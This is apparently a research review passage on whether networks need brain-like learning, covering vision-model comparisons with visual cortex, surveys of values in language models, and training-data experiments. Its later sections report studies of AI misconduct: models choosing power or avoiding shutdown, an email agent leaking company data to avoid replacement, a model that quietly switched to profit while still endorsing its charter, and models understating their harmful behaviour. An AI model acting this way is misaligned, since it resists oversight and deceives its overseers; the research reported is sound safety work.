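Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of voxels while a person looks at pictures. Researchers show a network the same pictures and use ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from the activity in one of the network's layers. They fit the regression on some of the pictures and score it by the correlation between predicted and actual responses to the rest.

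A voxel's response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to the next, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore often divide a model's correlation by the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation attainable. If the correlation is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.8, the normalised score is 0.5, and the network accounts for about 0.5², or 25%, of the variance that any model could explain.

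In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) applied this method to more than 600 vision models and eight sets of recordings. The table gives average normalised scores for six of the sets. The third column gives the squares of these averages, and the last gives estimates, from fitted curves, of where the scores would level off with unlimited data for fitting the weights. EEG and MEG measure the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head.

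| Recordings | Score | Share of explainable variance | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in macaques | 0.80 | 64% | above 0.9 |
| fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.69 | 48% | about 0.8 |
| fMRI, THINGS | 0.46 | 21% | 1.0 |
| MEG, THINGS | 0.45 | 21% | 1.0 |
| EEG, first set | 0.25 | 6% | 1.0 |
| EEG, second set | 0.45 | 20% | 1.0 |

So these models leave much of the variance unexplained, and more than half of it in most of the sets. Some of the shortfall comes from having too few recordings to fit the weights, since adding recordings raised the scores more than any change to the networks did. The predicted limits are extrapolations, however. Regression also doesn't penalise a network for encoding extra information, so even a score of 1.0 would show only that the brain's responses can be recovered from the network's activity, not that the two are organised alike.

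### Data, size and architecture

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Conwell and colleagues compared 224 models. Very different architectures achieved similar scores, and the most consistent influence was the variety of images a model had trained on, as Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues report in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026). This supports the view that data matter most, though Conwell and colleagues also warned that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible to tell good models from bad ones.

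Gokce and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training on more images raised a model's score more than adding parameters did, and both effects levelled off. Architecture made a large difference when training images were scarce. CORnet-S, a recurrent network inspired by the visual cortex, scored well after very little training, while transformers scored lower. With more training the gaps narrowed, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. Enough data can apparently make up for a less brain-like design, at least on this measure.

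Gokce and colleagues also trained networks partly on the brain recordings. The average score of a small vision transformer rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at classifying images fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. They conclude that the training signal, not just the architecture, limits how brain-like a model becomes. A gain of 0.006 is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true.

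Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested the effect of data more cleanly. They trained three copies of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, with the same architecture, length of training and number of images (10 million). One copy learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain with training, but the copy trained on photographs became the most similar on every measure and in most of the regions tested, including V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest this is because photographs resemble what people see.

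Model size also had a small effect. Increasing it from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the correlation, averaged over voxels, from 0.096 to 0.107. Training the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, raised its average from 0.03 to 0.09, so the untrained network already had about a third of the trained network's score. The 0.09 is below the smallest model's 0.096, so the two sets of numbers are probably not directly comparable.

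The network also came to resemble some regions sooner than others. For each of 15 regions, Raugel and colleagues found the point in training at which the score reached half its final value. Early visual areas such as V1 reached this point first and prefrontal areas last, and the timing correlated strongly with a region's distance from V1 (0.91). Regions that the network matched later also tend to grow more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and contain less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85).

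Raugel and colleagues think a network's training might therefore serve as a model of how the brain develops. A simpler explanation is that prefrontal areas respond to complex features, and any learner that builds complex features out of simple ones will acquire them late. All the scans came from adults, so they cannot show when a child's brain acquires each representation. If children acquire representations in the same order as networks, brains and networks would share a course of learning as well as an endpoint, which would be better evidence that the learning rule matters little. The conference version, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (2026), reports similar scores for seven other vision models, so the pattern of similarity in space and time is not peculiar to DINOv3.

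### The dimensions that networks and brains share

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) comes closest to answering the question the surveys left open. Chen and Bonner split the activity of many networks into principal components, which are uncorrelated dimensions ordered by how much variance they explain, and gave each of more than 200,000 dimensions two scores. The universality score measures how well the activity of other networks predicts the dimension, and the brain similarity score measures how well activity in a person's visual cortex predicts it, averaged over eight people.

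Chen and Bonner examined three groups of networks, which differed in random seed, architecture or task. In all three, most dimensions were specific to one network and absent from the brain, but the few that nearly every network shared were also strongly present in the brain. The correlation between a dimension's universality across networks and its presence in the brain was between 0.61 and 0.68. Almost none of the dimensions found in only a few networks appeared in the brain. Reducing each network to its ten, or even five, most universal dimensions did not lower its RSA similarity to visual cortex, and on average raised it slightly.

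The structure of natural images explains these dimensions better than backpropagation does, because a by-product of backpropagation would be unlikely to appear in a cortex that learns some other way. Architecture alone does not explain them either, because the dimensions that untrained networks shared were much less similar to the brain. The universal dimensions of trained networks also grouped pictures by meaning, with clusters for food, animals and sports, while those of untrained networks mostly reflected features such as gradual changes in brightness.

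However, the universal dimensions also tend to have the most variance, and high-variance dimensions dominate RSA scores. Ten dimensions could therefore be enough to produce a high score without being enough to do what a brain does. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank by variance, the correlations between universality and brain similarity fell but remained positive, at between 0.29 and 0.40.

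The method also starts from the networks' dimensions and looks for them in the brain, so it cannot detect anything that only the brain represents. And the networks in each group had learned from the same images. Chen and Bonner ran a preliminary check on networks trained on different collections, such as faces or places, and again found shared dimensions that resembled the brain's, but these collections were all natural images too.

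### What the objective contributes

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) kept the images, architecture and training procedure the same and changed only the labels. The standard task for these images has 1,000 classes. To make coarser labels, they split the images at the median of the first principal component of a pretrained network's representations, which gives two classes. Splitting along the second and third components as well gives eight. A label then carries three bits of information, compared with about ten for 1,000 classes.

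Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to the brain areas that recognise objects, in both people and macaques, as networks trained on 1,000. The difference was larger when the networks were compared with human judgments. About 12,000 people had made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three objects, and the eight-class network matched the similarities derived from those choices better than the 1,000-class network or any of the leading pretrained models tested. Even a network trained with coarse labels on about 1% of the images did better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

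However, when Mehta and Bonner derived the coarse classes from raw pixels, so that they reflected features like brightness and contrast, the trained networks were less similar to the high-level areas than an untrained network was. So the same data and learning rule can produce a more or a less human-like representation, depending on which differences the objective rewards. This is good evidence that the objective matters, but it does not test whether the learning rule does.

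The eight classes came from networks that had already learned from detailed labels or captions, so Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand, by asking whether an object is natural or artificial, whether it fits in the hands, and whether it belongs indoors or outdoors. These did about as well as 1,000 classes in the brain comparison and better in the comparison with human judgments. But they chose those distinctions because the visual cortex is known to be organised by them, so some knowledge of the brain still went into the labels. The results also do not show that a brain learns from such categories, though Mehta and Bonner list several regions that could supply them, including the amygdala and the thalamus.

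In *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model that was not trained on images to predict activity in the visual cortex. They gave the model captions of scenes that eight people had viewed in a scanner, and predicted the people's brain activity from the model's representations of the captions. This worked across the higher visual areas. They could also do the reverse, using a person's brain activity to pick out a suitable caption for the scene. Full captions predicted brain activity better than lists of the objects in the scene, or than the caption's words processed one at a time.

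The two systems being compared already had something in common. People wrote the captions after looking at the pictures, so human vision had already influenced what they mentioned. The language model had also been trained further to represent different captions of the same picture similarly. Doerig and colleagues add that the people in the scanner, who had to say whether they had seen each picture before, may have silently described the scenes to themselves.

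A second experiment by Doerig and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They trained ten pairs of image networks with the same pictures, architecture and random seeds. One network in each pair learned to predict the language model's representation of the caption, and the other learned to name the objects. The caption-trained networks were more similar to the brain across a wide range of higher visual areas, so the objective again made a difference when the data and the learning rule stayed the same. With only 48,000 training images, they also did better in most comparisons than 13 well-known models trained on at least a million.

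### Different models with the same score

Höfling and colleagues took up Conwell's worry about flexible methods. They compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. The leading models included ones trained to predict missing parts of videos, to match pictures with captions, and to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. In most brain regions, several models scored too close to the top to separate. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This is a low standard because a single person's scan is noisy. The average of the other nine people's scans set a much higher one.

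They then proposed a stricter test, which compares how well a model layer predicts several brain areas with how well another person's V1 predicts them. Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, neighbouring areas somewhat less well, and distant areas poorly. Suppose this human profile is (1.0, 0.8, 0.3) for V1, V2 and an area that responds to faces, while one model layer has the profile (0.9, 0.7, 0.3) and another has (0.9, 0.8, 1.0). An ordinary benchmark would rank the layers equal because both score 0.9 on V1. But the first layer's profile has a correlation of almost 1 with the human profile, while the second's is about −0.7 because that layer predicts the face area even better than it predicts V1.

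The real profiles were very consistent from person to person, and every model fell short of that consistency. The video models with the highest ordinary scores did particularly badly in most regions. Höfling and colleagues suggest that a moderately high score may reflect general-purpose features suited to the statistics of natural scenes rather than the brain's particular computations. That would fit Chen and Bonner's results but limit what those results show. Data may determine a broad set of common features, while architecture, the learning rule or chance determines the rest.

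However, the shortfall doesn't show that the learning rule is the cause, because two people who share a rule also share a species and an anatomy, and had similar childhoods. The recurrent networks described earlier, in which e-prop and backpropagation were about equally far from monkeys' neurons, are a more direct test of the rule, though a much smaller one.

### Architecture and evolution

Some of the resemblance between networks and brains does not come from learning. In Mehta and Bonner's comparisons, trained networks resembled people's early visual areas hardly more than untrained ones did, and the untrained network was the best match for V1 in macaques. They attribute this to convolution and pooling, which make a network process small neighbouring patches of an image in the same way and then combine the results. Engineers built these operations into the networks, much as evolution built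 local connections into the visual system.

Evolution also complicates the comparison of data. An adult's visual system reflects both a lifetime of seeing and a long history of selection in the same kind of world. Of the five ingredients, evolution supplied the brain's architecture, its starting weights and perhaps much of its objective. A network starts with less built in and has to learn more from its training images. When the two end up alike, it is hard to say whether the network has learned what a brain learns in childhood or what a brain inherits from evolution.

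Animals raised in controlled surroundings could test the claim better than scans of adults do, because researchers know what the animals have seen and can give a network nearly the same visual experience. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports that self-supervised models can solve the same object recognition tasks as newborn chicks. It proposes controlled comparisons of different learning rules as future work.

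### Reward and valuation

None of these studies compares a network with the brain circuits that assign value. Raugel and colleagues found some similarity in the prefrontal cortex, in Brodmann areas 44 and 45 and the inferior frontal sulcus, but neuroscientists usually associate valuation with other regions, such as the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum. The people scanned also only looked at pictures and reported whether they had seen them before, so they had no reason to weigh one outcome against another.

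The best-known link between AI and the brain's reward system is that dopamine neurons' activity resembles the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning, the difference between the reward a system receives and the reward it expected. This is a similarity between teaching signals, and two systems that both learn from prediction errors can still come to value entirely different things, because the errors depend on what counts as a reward.

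This gap matters especially if Byrnes is right that human motives come mainly from reward signals in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A network could then match the visual cortex perfectly and still lack whatever makes a person care about what they see. The brain comparisons provide some evidence for the claim about representations but almost none about values.

What matters to an animal may also affect how it perceives. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* reports that human vision has a bias towards animals, which ordinary networks lack. The researchers tested networks with recurrent connections, more natural images, greater sensitivity to overall shape, and training related to language, but none showed the bias or captured the brain's representations well. By elimination, they suspect that the bias arose because animal-like objects were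 especially relevant while the human visual system was learning. If so, part of how people see depends on what mattered to them, and a network trained only on pictures and labels may not learn it.

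## Measuring the values language models take from human text

Researchers can learn almost nothing about a network's values by comparing it with brains, but they can question language models directly. These models learn from human writing by backpropagation, without a childhood or built-in social instincts. If they still end up with human-like values, the argument goes, those values must come from the text, and a system can acquire them without learning as people do.

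If language models take their values from human text, those values must resemble people's, and the resemblance must come from the text rather than from post-training, in which developers shape a model's conduct. Most studies test only for the resemblance.

### Moral concepts in base models

Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five inside seven base models, which have had only pretraining, and inside the post-trained version of each.

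Yu and colleagues gave every model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and recorded its internal activity at the last token. To get a direction for each foundation, they took the average activity for its scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as mere breaches of social norms. For example, if activity averages (3, 1) for care scenarios and (1, 1) for the contrast, the direction is (1, 0), and a new text with activity (2, 5) has a care score of 2. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

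All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, which is good evidence that post-training does not create these concepts from nothing. In the weakest cases, though, a post about the relevant foundation outscored a comparison post only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Post-training strengthened care in one Llama model and sanctity in a Mistral model, and weakened all five foundations in a Qwen model.

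Yu and colleagues also added each direction to a model's activity while it answered a moral questionnaire, and the answers nearly always shifted as expected. The size of the shift depended heavily on post-training. Adding a direction at the same relative strength had about 20 times as much effect in the post-trained Mistral model as in its base version, but only a quarter to a half as much effect in post-trained Qwen models as in their base versions. So pretraining may supply the concepts while post-training largely determines how much they influence the answers.

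### The same questions for models and people

Another common framework is Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, power and tradition. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured these values in ten leading models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and in 47 people in the United States.

Everyone first took a standard questionnaire, which gives 40 short portraits of people and asks respondents to rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 to 6. They then chose between courses of action in situations taken from Reddit. In one, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to play on a bouncy castle at his new partner's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss introductions to new partners first. The mother could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement,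 focus on her son's enjoyment, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Each option expresses a different value, and a respondent's score for a value is how often they choose the option that expresses it.

The average scores of people and models correlated at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the scenarios. Any two models chose almost identically overall in the scenarios, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Translating the questionnaire into Chinese hardly changed the models' scores, so the English wording probably did not cause the agreement between American and Chinese models.

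These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each compares only ten averages. If people and models both score seven values at around 5 and three at around 3, the correlation is 0.90 even when their scores within each group are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.3. Also, if half the people value tradition and half dislike it, a model that gives tradition a middling score will match their average but none of them individually.

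Another problem with the scenarios is that some of the options, which GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote, are better advice than others. Many people would propose the meeting about the bouncy castle whatever their values, so agreement on the scenarios may partly reflect a shared sense of what good advice is.

The models probably do vary less than people, but the study exaggerates the difference because some of the apparent variety among people is noise. Each person answered only about 110 scenario questions, so the estimate of how often they choose the option representing a given value, when it is available, could be off by 15 percentage points. Most of the models answered 15,000, so their estimates could be off by only about one point.

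### Where models and people differ

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models' ratings of how wrong various actions were with those of a nationally representative US sample. The models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest difference was on violations of loyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

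For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the US sample. This is some evidence against the view that models simply absorb human values from text, since larger models generally predict text better. But the people who write most online text aren't representative of Americans, so a model could move closer to its training text and further from the survey. Post-training could also explain the pattern. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but acknowledges that the study cannot show which stage of training caused the differences.

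Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, again using Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.99, because distance reflects how strongly a respondent holds their values overall, which correlation ignores. Huang and colleagues likewise found that models and people differed mainly in the size of their scores, not in the order of their priorities.

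Zhang and colleagues also report that about half of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the population of any country. But they compared one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people, and one person who took a survey many times would also vary less than a country's population. Similarity between different models is better evidence of uniformity. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, and all three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

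### Endorsed and enacted values

The values a model endorses on a questionnaire are a poor guide to its choices. In Huang and colleagues' study, the correlation between questionnaire scores and scenario choices was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values, unrelated scores would produce correlations at least this strong, positive or negative, about 37% and 24% of the time, respectively. The study therefore does not establish that endorsement predicts choice in either group. It also gives no reason to think that the gap between endorsement and choice is unique to AI, or that a system with such a gap has no values.

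In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked a model which of the ten values advice to a particular person should encourage, had it write the advice, and used another model to judge which values the advice did encourage. They compared the two sets of values within each situation instead of averaging. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, and random answers would have scored about 0.30. Reasoning step by step before giving the advice lowered agreement in three of the four models. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because the judging model made mistakes.

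The measured gap between the values models state and the choices they make also depends on which answers the researcher allows. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models say that they have no preference between two abstract values makes their remaining preferences much better predictors of their choices. When the same answer is allowed in concrete situations, many models give it constantly, and the correlation between stated preferences and choices falls to around zero or below.

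*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models can often recognise which trait a questionnaire item is about and give the socially desirable answer. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality had weak or negative correlations with the corresponding behaviour, although in people such scores have some connection with behaviour.

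In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on traits ranging from empathy to cognitive style, yet a single dimension explained 47.1% of the differences between models' scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have inner experiences and how socially desirable its answers were. The researchers suspect that post-training contributes to this dimension, because developers may train models to be agreeable and not to pass themselves off as human, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the questionnaires partly measure the effects of post-training, which would have to be excluded to show that models take their values from human text.

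Asking models to predict their own behaviour works no better. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models questions such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, and then measured how often they did. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test questions, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do with those questions worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models also understated harmful behaviour when describing themselves. Their predictions seem to reflect what they learned about how AI assistants tend to behave, with little information specific to themselves.

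### Whether the preferences fit together

A system's choices might still form a consistent set of priorities even if its descriptions of itself are unreliable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

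Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. Their preferences also rarely formed circles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce a circle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When they could answer freely, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

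Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data caused this, much as similar data may cause concepts to converge. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the agreement among their models to post-training. Neither study varied the two separately, so both explanations remain possible. Some of the preferences were far from anything most people would endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

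In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They rewrote 100 of the outcomes in seven versions, from worst to best, such as a recession ranging from severe to mild. Models chose between each version and the same 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers an outcome to a statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement. A model failed a comparison if it chose any version less often than the next-worse one.

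On average, models passed 59.5% of these comparisons, even though they picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning before answering helped, but the largest model was not the most consistent.

| GPT-5.4 model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

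One fewer choice out of 20 is enough to fail the test, but a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, and its choices changed little from one version to the next. The only base model passed 10.1% of the time, though its choices followed a rising curve about as closely as the other models' did. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its probabilities, which may have revealed tiny dips that would not show up in whole answers. It is therefore too early to conclude that pretraining alone produces incoherent preferences.

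The two studies are compatible. Large models have fairly orderly preferences over a fixed list of outcomes, but these don't extend reliably to small variations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in financial choices. Models rarely contradicted themselves about risk and return, but they often changed their answers when the researchers swapped the labels or positions of the options.

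Whether these preferences affect behavior depends on the task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, some of which the training objectives did not explain. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences elicited by direct questions did not consistently explain how models played strategic games. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

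### Modelling a value and having it

A system can represent a value without having it, as in Byrnes's example of the ice cream queue. Pretraining requires only the representation, because the model has to predict both kind and cruel writers. A base model answers a moral question by guessing how the text would continue, and a different opening may lead it to predict a speaker with different values. Yu and colleagues' directions could all represent values that the model doesn't hold. Similarly, a novelist needs a concept of care to write a cruel character well, and changing that concept would change what the character says.

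If a system holds a value rather than just representing it, the value should keep its priority in unfamiliar situations and when acting on it means giving something up. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this distinction in a second experiment. Four models picked the option that matched a named value 88.7% of the time, and did slightly worse when told to answer as someone who held that value. The researchers interpret this as a gap between knowing a value and acting on it. But in both cases the prompt names the value and the model has to choose behaviour that fits it, so both mainly test how well the model represents the value.

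The distinction seems to make no practical difference as long as a model reliably imitates a caring person, because it will then do what a caring person would do. The imitation might fail in situations unlike anything in the text, or after long training on rewards, when Byrnes expects the influence of pretraining to fade. Answers to questionnaires and everyday dilemmas cannot show whether it would fail, because they mostly test situations in which human text is a good guide.

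The evidence shows that a network doesn't need a brain-like learning rule to acquire human-like moral concepts or give broadly human-like answers. It doesn't show that the learning rule is irrelevant, because every model in these studies learned by backpropagation, and another rule might have produced different priorities from the same text. People also wrote the text, so the values in it may depend on how humans learn. Researchers can't separate the effect of the text from that of post-training by measuring finished models. To do that, they have to change the text and keep post-training the same.

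## Changing the data: experiments on what models come to value

The web contains a great deal of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive or harm people, and a model trained on this material may learn to expect an AI to behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of such text. They then gave all four the same post-training.

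### Text about good and bad AIs

The first model read ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed nearly everything about AI, about 9% of the text, and repeated other documents to replace it. The third and fourth read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, such as invented news articles, research papers and film summaries in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in the third model's documents and does what its developers would want in the fourth's. Comparing these two models separates the effect of how the AIs in the documents behave from the effect of reading more about AI.

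The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI two actions, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always has some appeal, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The misalignment score is how often a model picks that action, averaged over four wordings of the prompt with the options in both orders. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

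| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra, about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra, about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Documents about aligned AIs cut the score from 45% to 9%, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. Post-training narrowed the gap between the first and last models from about 36 percentage points to between 22 and 29, depending on the instructions that preceded each question (the table uses "You are an AI assistant").

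The experiment gives weaker evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. Answering at random or always picking the first option would score 50%, so a score of 45% may mostly reflect the lack of a clear preference. Documents about misaligned AIs could create a bad preference, but the timing mattered. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base training, the score reached 74% and was still 48% after post-training. When they added the documents throughout pretraining, the model ended up better than the first one after post-training. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

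Each version was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary with the random seed. The synthetic documents also closely resembled the test. Stories about kind AI companions in less dangerous settings helped much less, and the models' scores on five broad personality traits hardly differed. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, which is close to representing a value without having it.

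### From documents to conduct

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy of the model read documents about aligned AIs, another read documents about misaligned AIs, and a third read neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy that had read about aligned AIs did best and the copy that had read about misaligned AIs did worst, but the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. On most tests of behavior in conversation, the two kinds of documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

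OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the topic of alignment more salient, however the AI in them behaved. If so, text can improve a model's behavior without the model imitating the behavior the text describes.

Documents can have a larger effect when training continues with examples of the desired behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on documents about how the model should behave. The first copy's documents attributed its taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the second copy's to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions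 on political questions.

Several solutions fit the cheese conversations equally well, as with the single training case in the two-weight example. Both copies were trained on the same conversations with the same objective and learning rule, so the difference between them came from the weights each had when this training began, which earlier data had shaped.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a more serious problem, in which a model acting as an email agent learns it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it, for instance by leaking company data. Training models first on documents explaining why a model should accept replacement, then on example conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. These results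 are more encouraging than OpenAI's, perhaps because the later training showed the models how to act on what they had read.

How long such an effect lasts depends on the later training data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. A model with about 110 billion parameters first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair principles. It then learned from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

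This looks very fragile, but the other 8,028 examples in that stage gave no information about which motive should win. Only the 164 settled the question, much as a second training case settled it for the two weights. So the influence of earlier data may last only where later data leave a choice open, which partly supports Byrnes's worry that the influence of pretraining will fade during long training on rewards.

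The model that now mostly chose profit still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so conversation with it would not have revealed the change. Baines and colleagues also found that documents were a poor substitute for demonstrations. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, a model trained on documents about the charter followed the other two only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never trained on those documents.

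### Values that reward models inherit

Earlier training can also affect the objective of later training. Developers often post-train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses roughly as people would. They usually make the reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of responses, labeled to show which one people preferred. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) found that the scores also depend on which language model the developers started from.

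In one study, researchers tested ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead, and ranked possible answers by the scores each model gave them. The answers came from psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just favouring certain words whatever the question.

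The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Two normal distributions that far apart still overlap by more than 80%. The difference was clearer among the highest-scoring answers in the whole vocabulary. For Gemma-based models, an average of five of the top ten were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words.

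These top answers matter because the standard form of this training pushes a language model towards

*P*(*y*) ∝ *P*₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)),

where *P*₀(*y*) is the original probability of the answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β sets how strongly rewards count. Suppose β*r* is higher by 1 for "freedom" than for "love". If the language model started with equal probabilities for both, training would make "freedom" about 2.7 times as likely. If it already favoured "freedom" by two to one, the ratio would become about 5.4. A developer who builds both the language model and the reward model from Llama could therefore introduce Llama's bias twice.

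To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that was not enough for a reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's did. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, although their developers had used a method that may preserve more of the original model.

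The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. The difference therefore began before post-training, but its cause could be something other than the pretraining text, because the two families also differ in architecture and other details of training, and the study did not vary these separately. The study does show that starting weights can influence what a reward model scores highly even when the later data and objective are identical. This counts against any version of the claim that is limited to the last stage of training.

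### Broad misconduct from a narrow dataset

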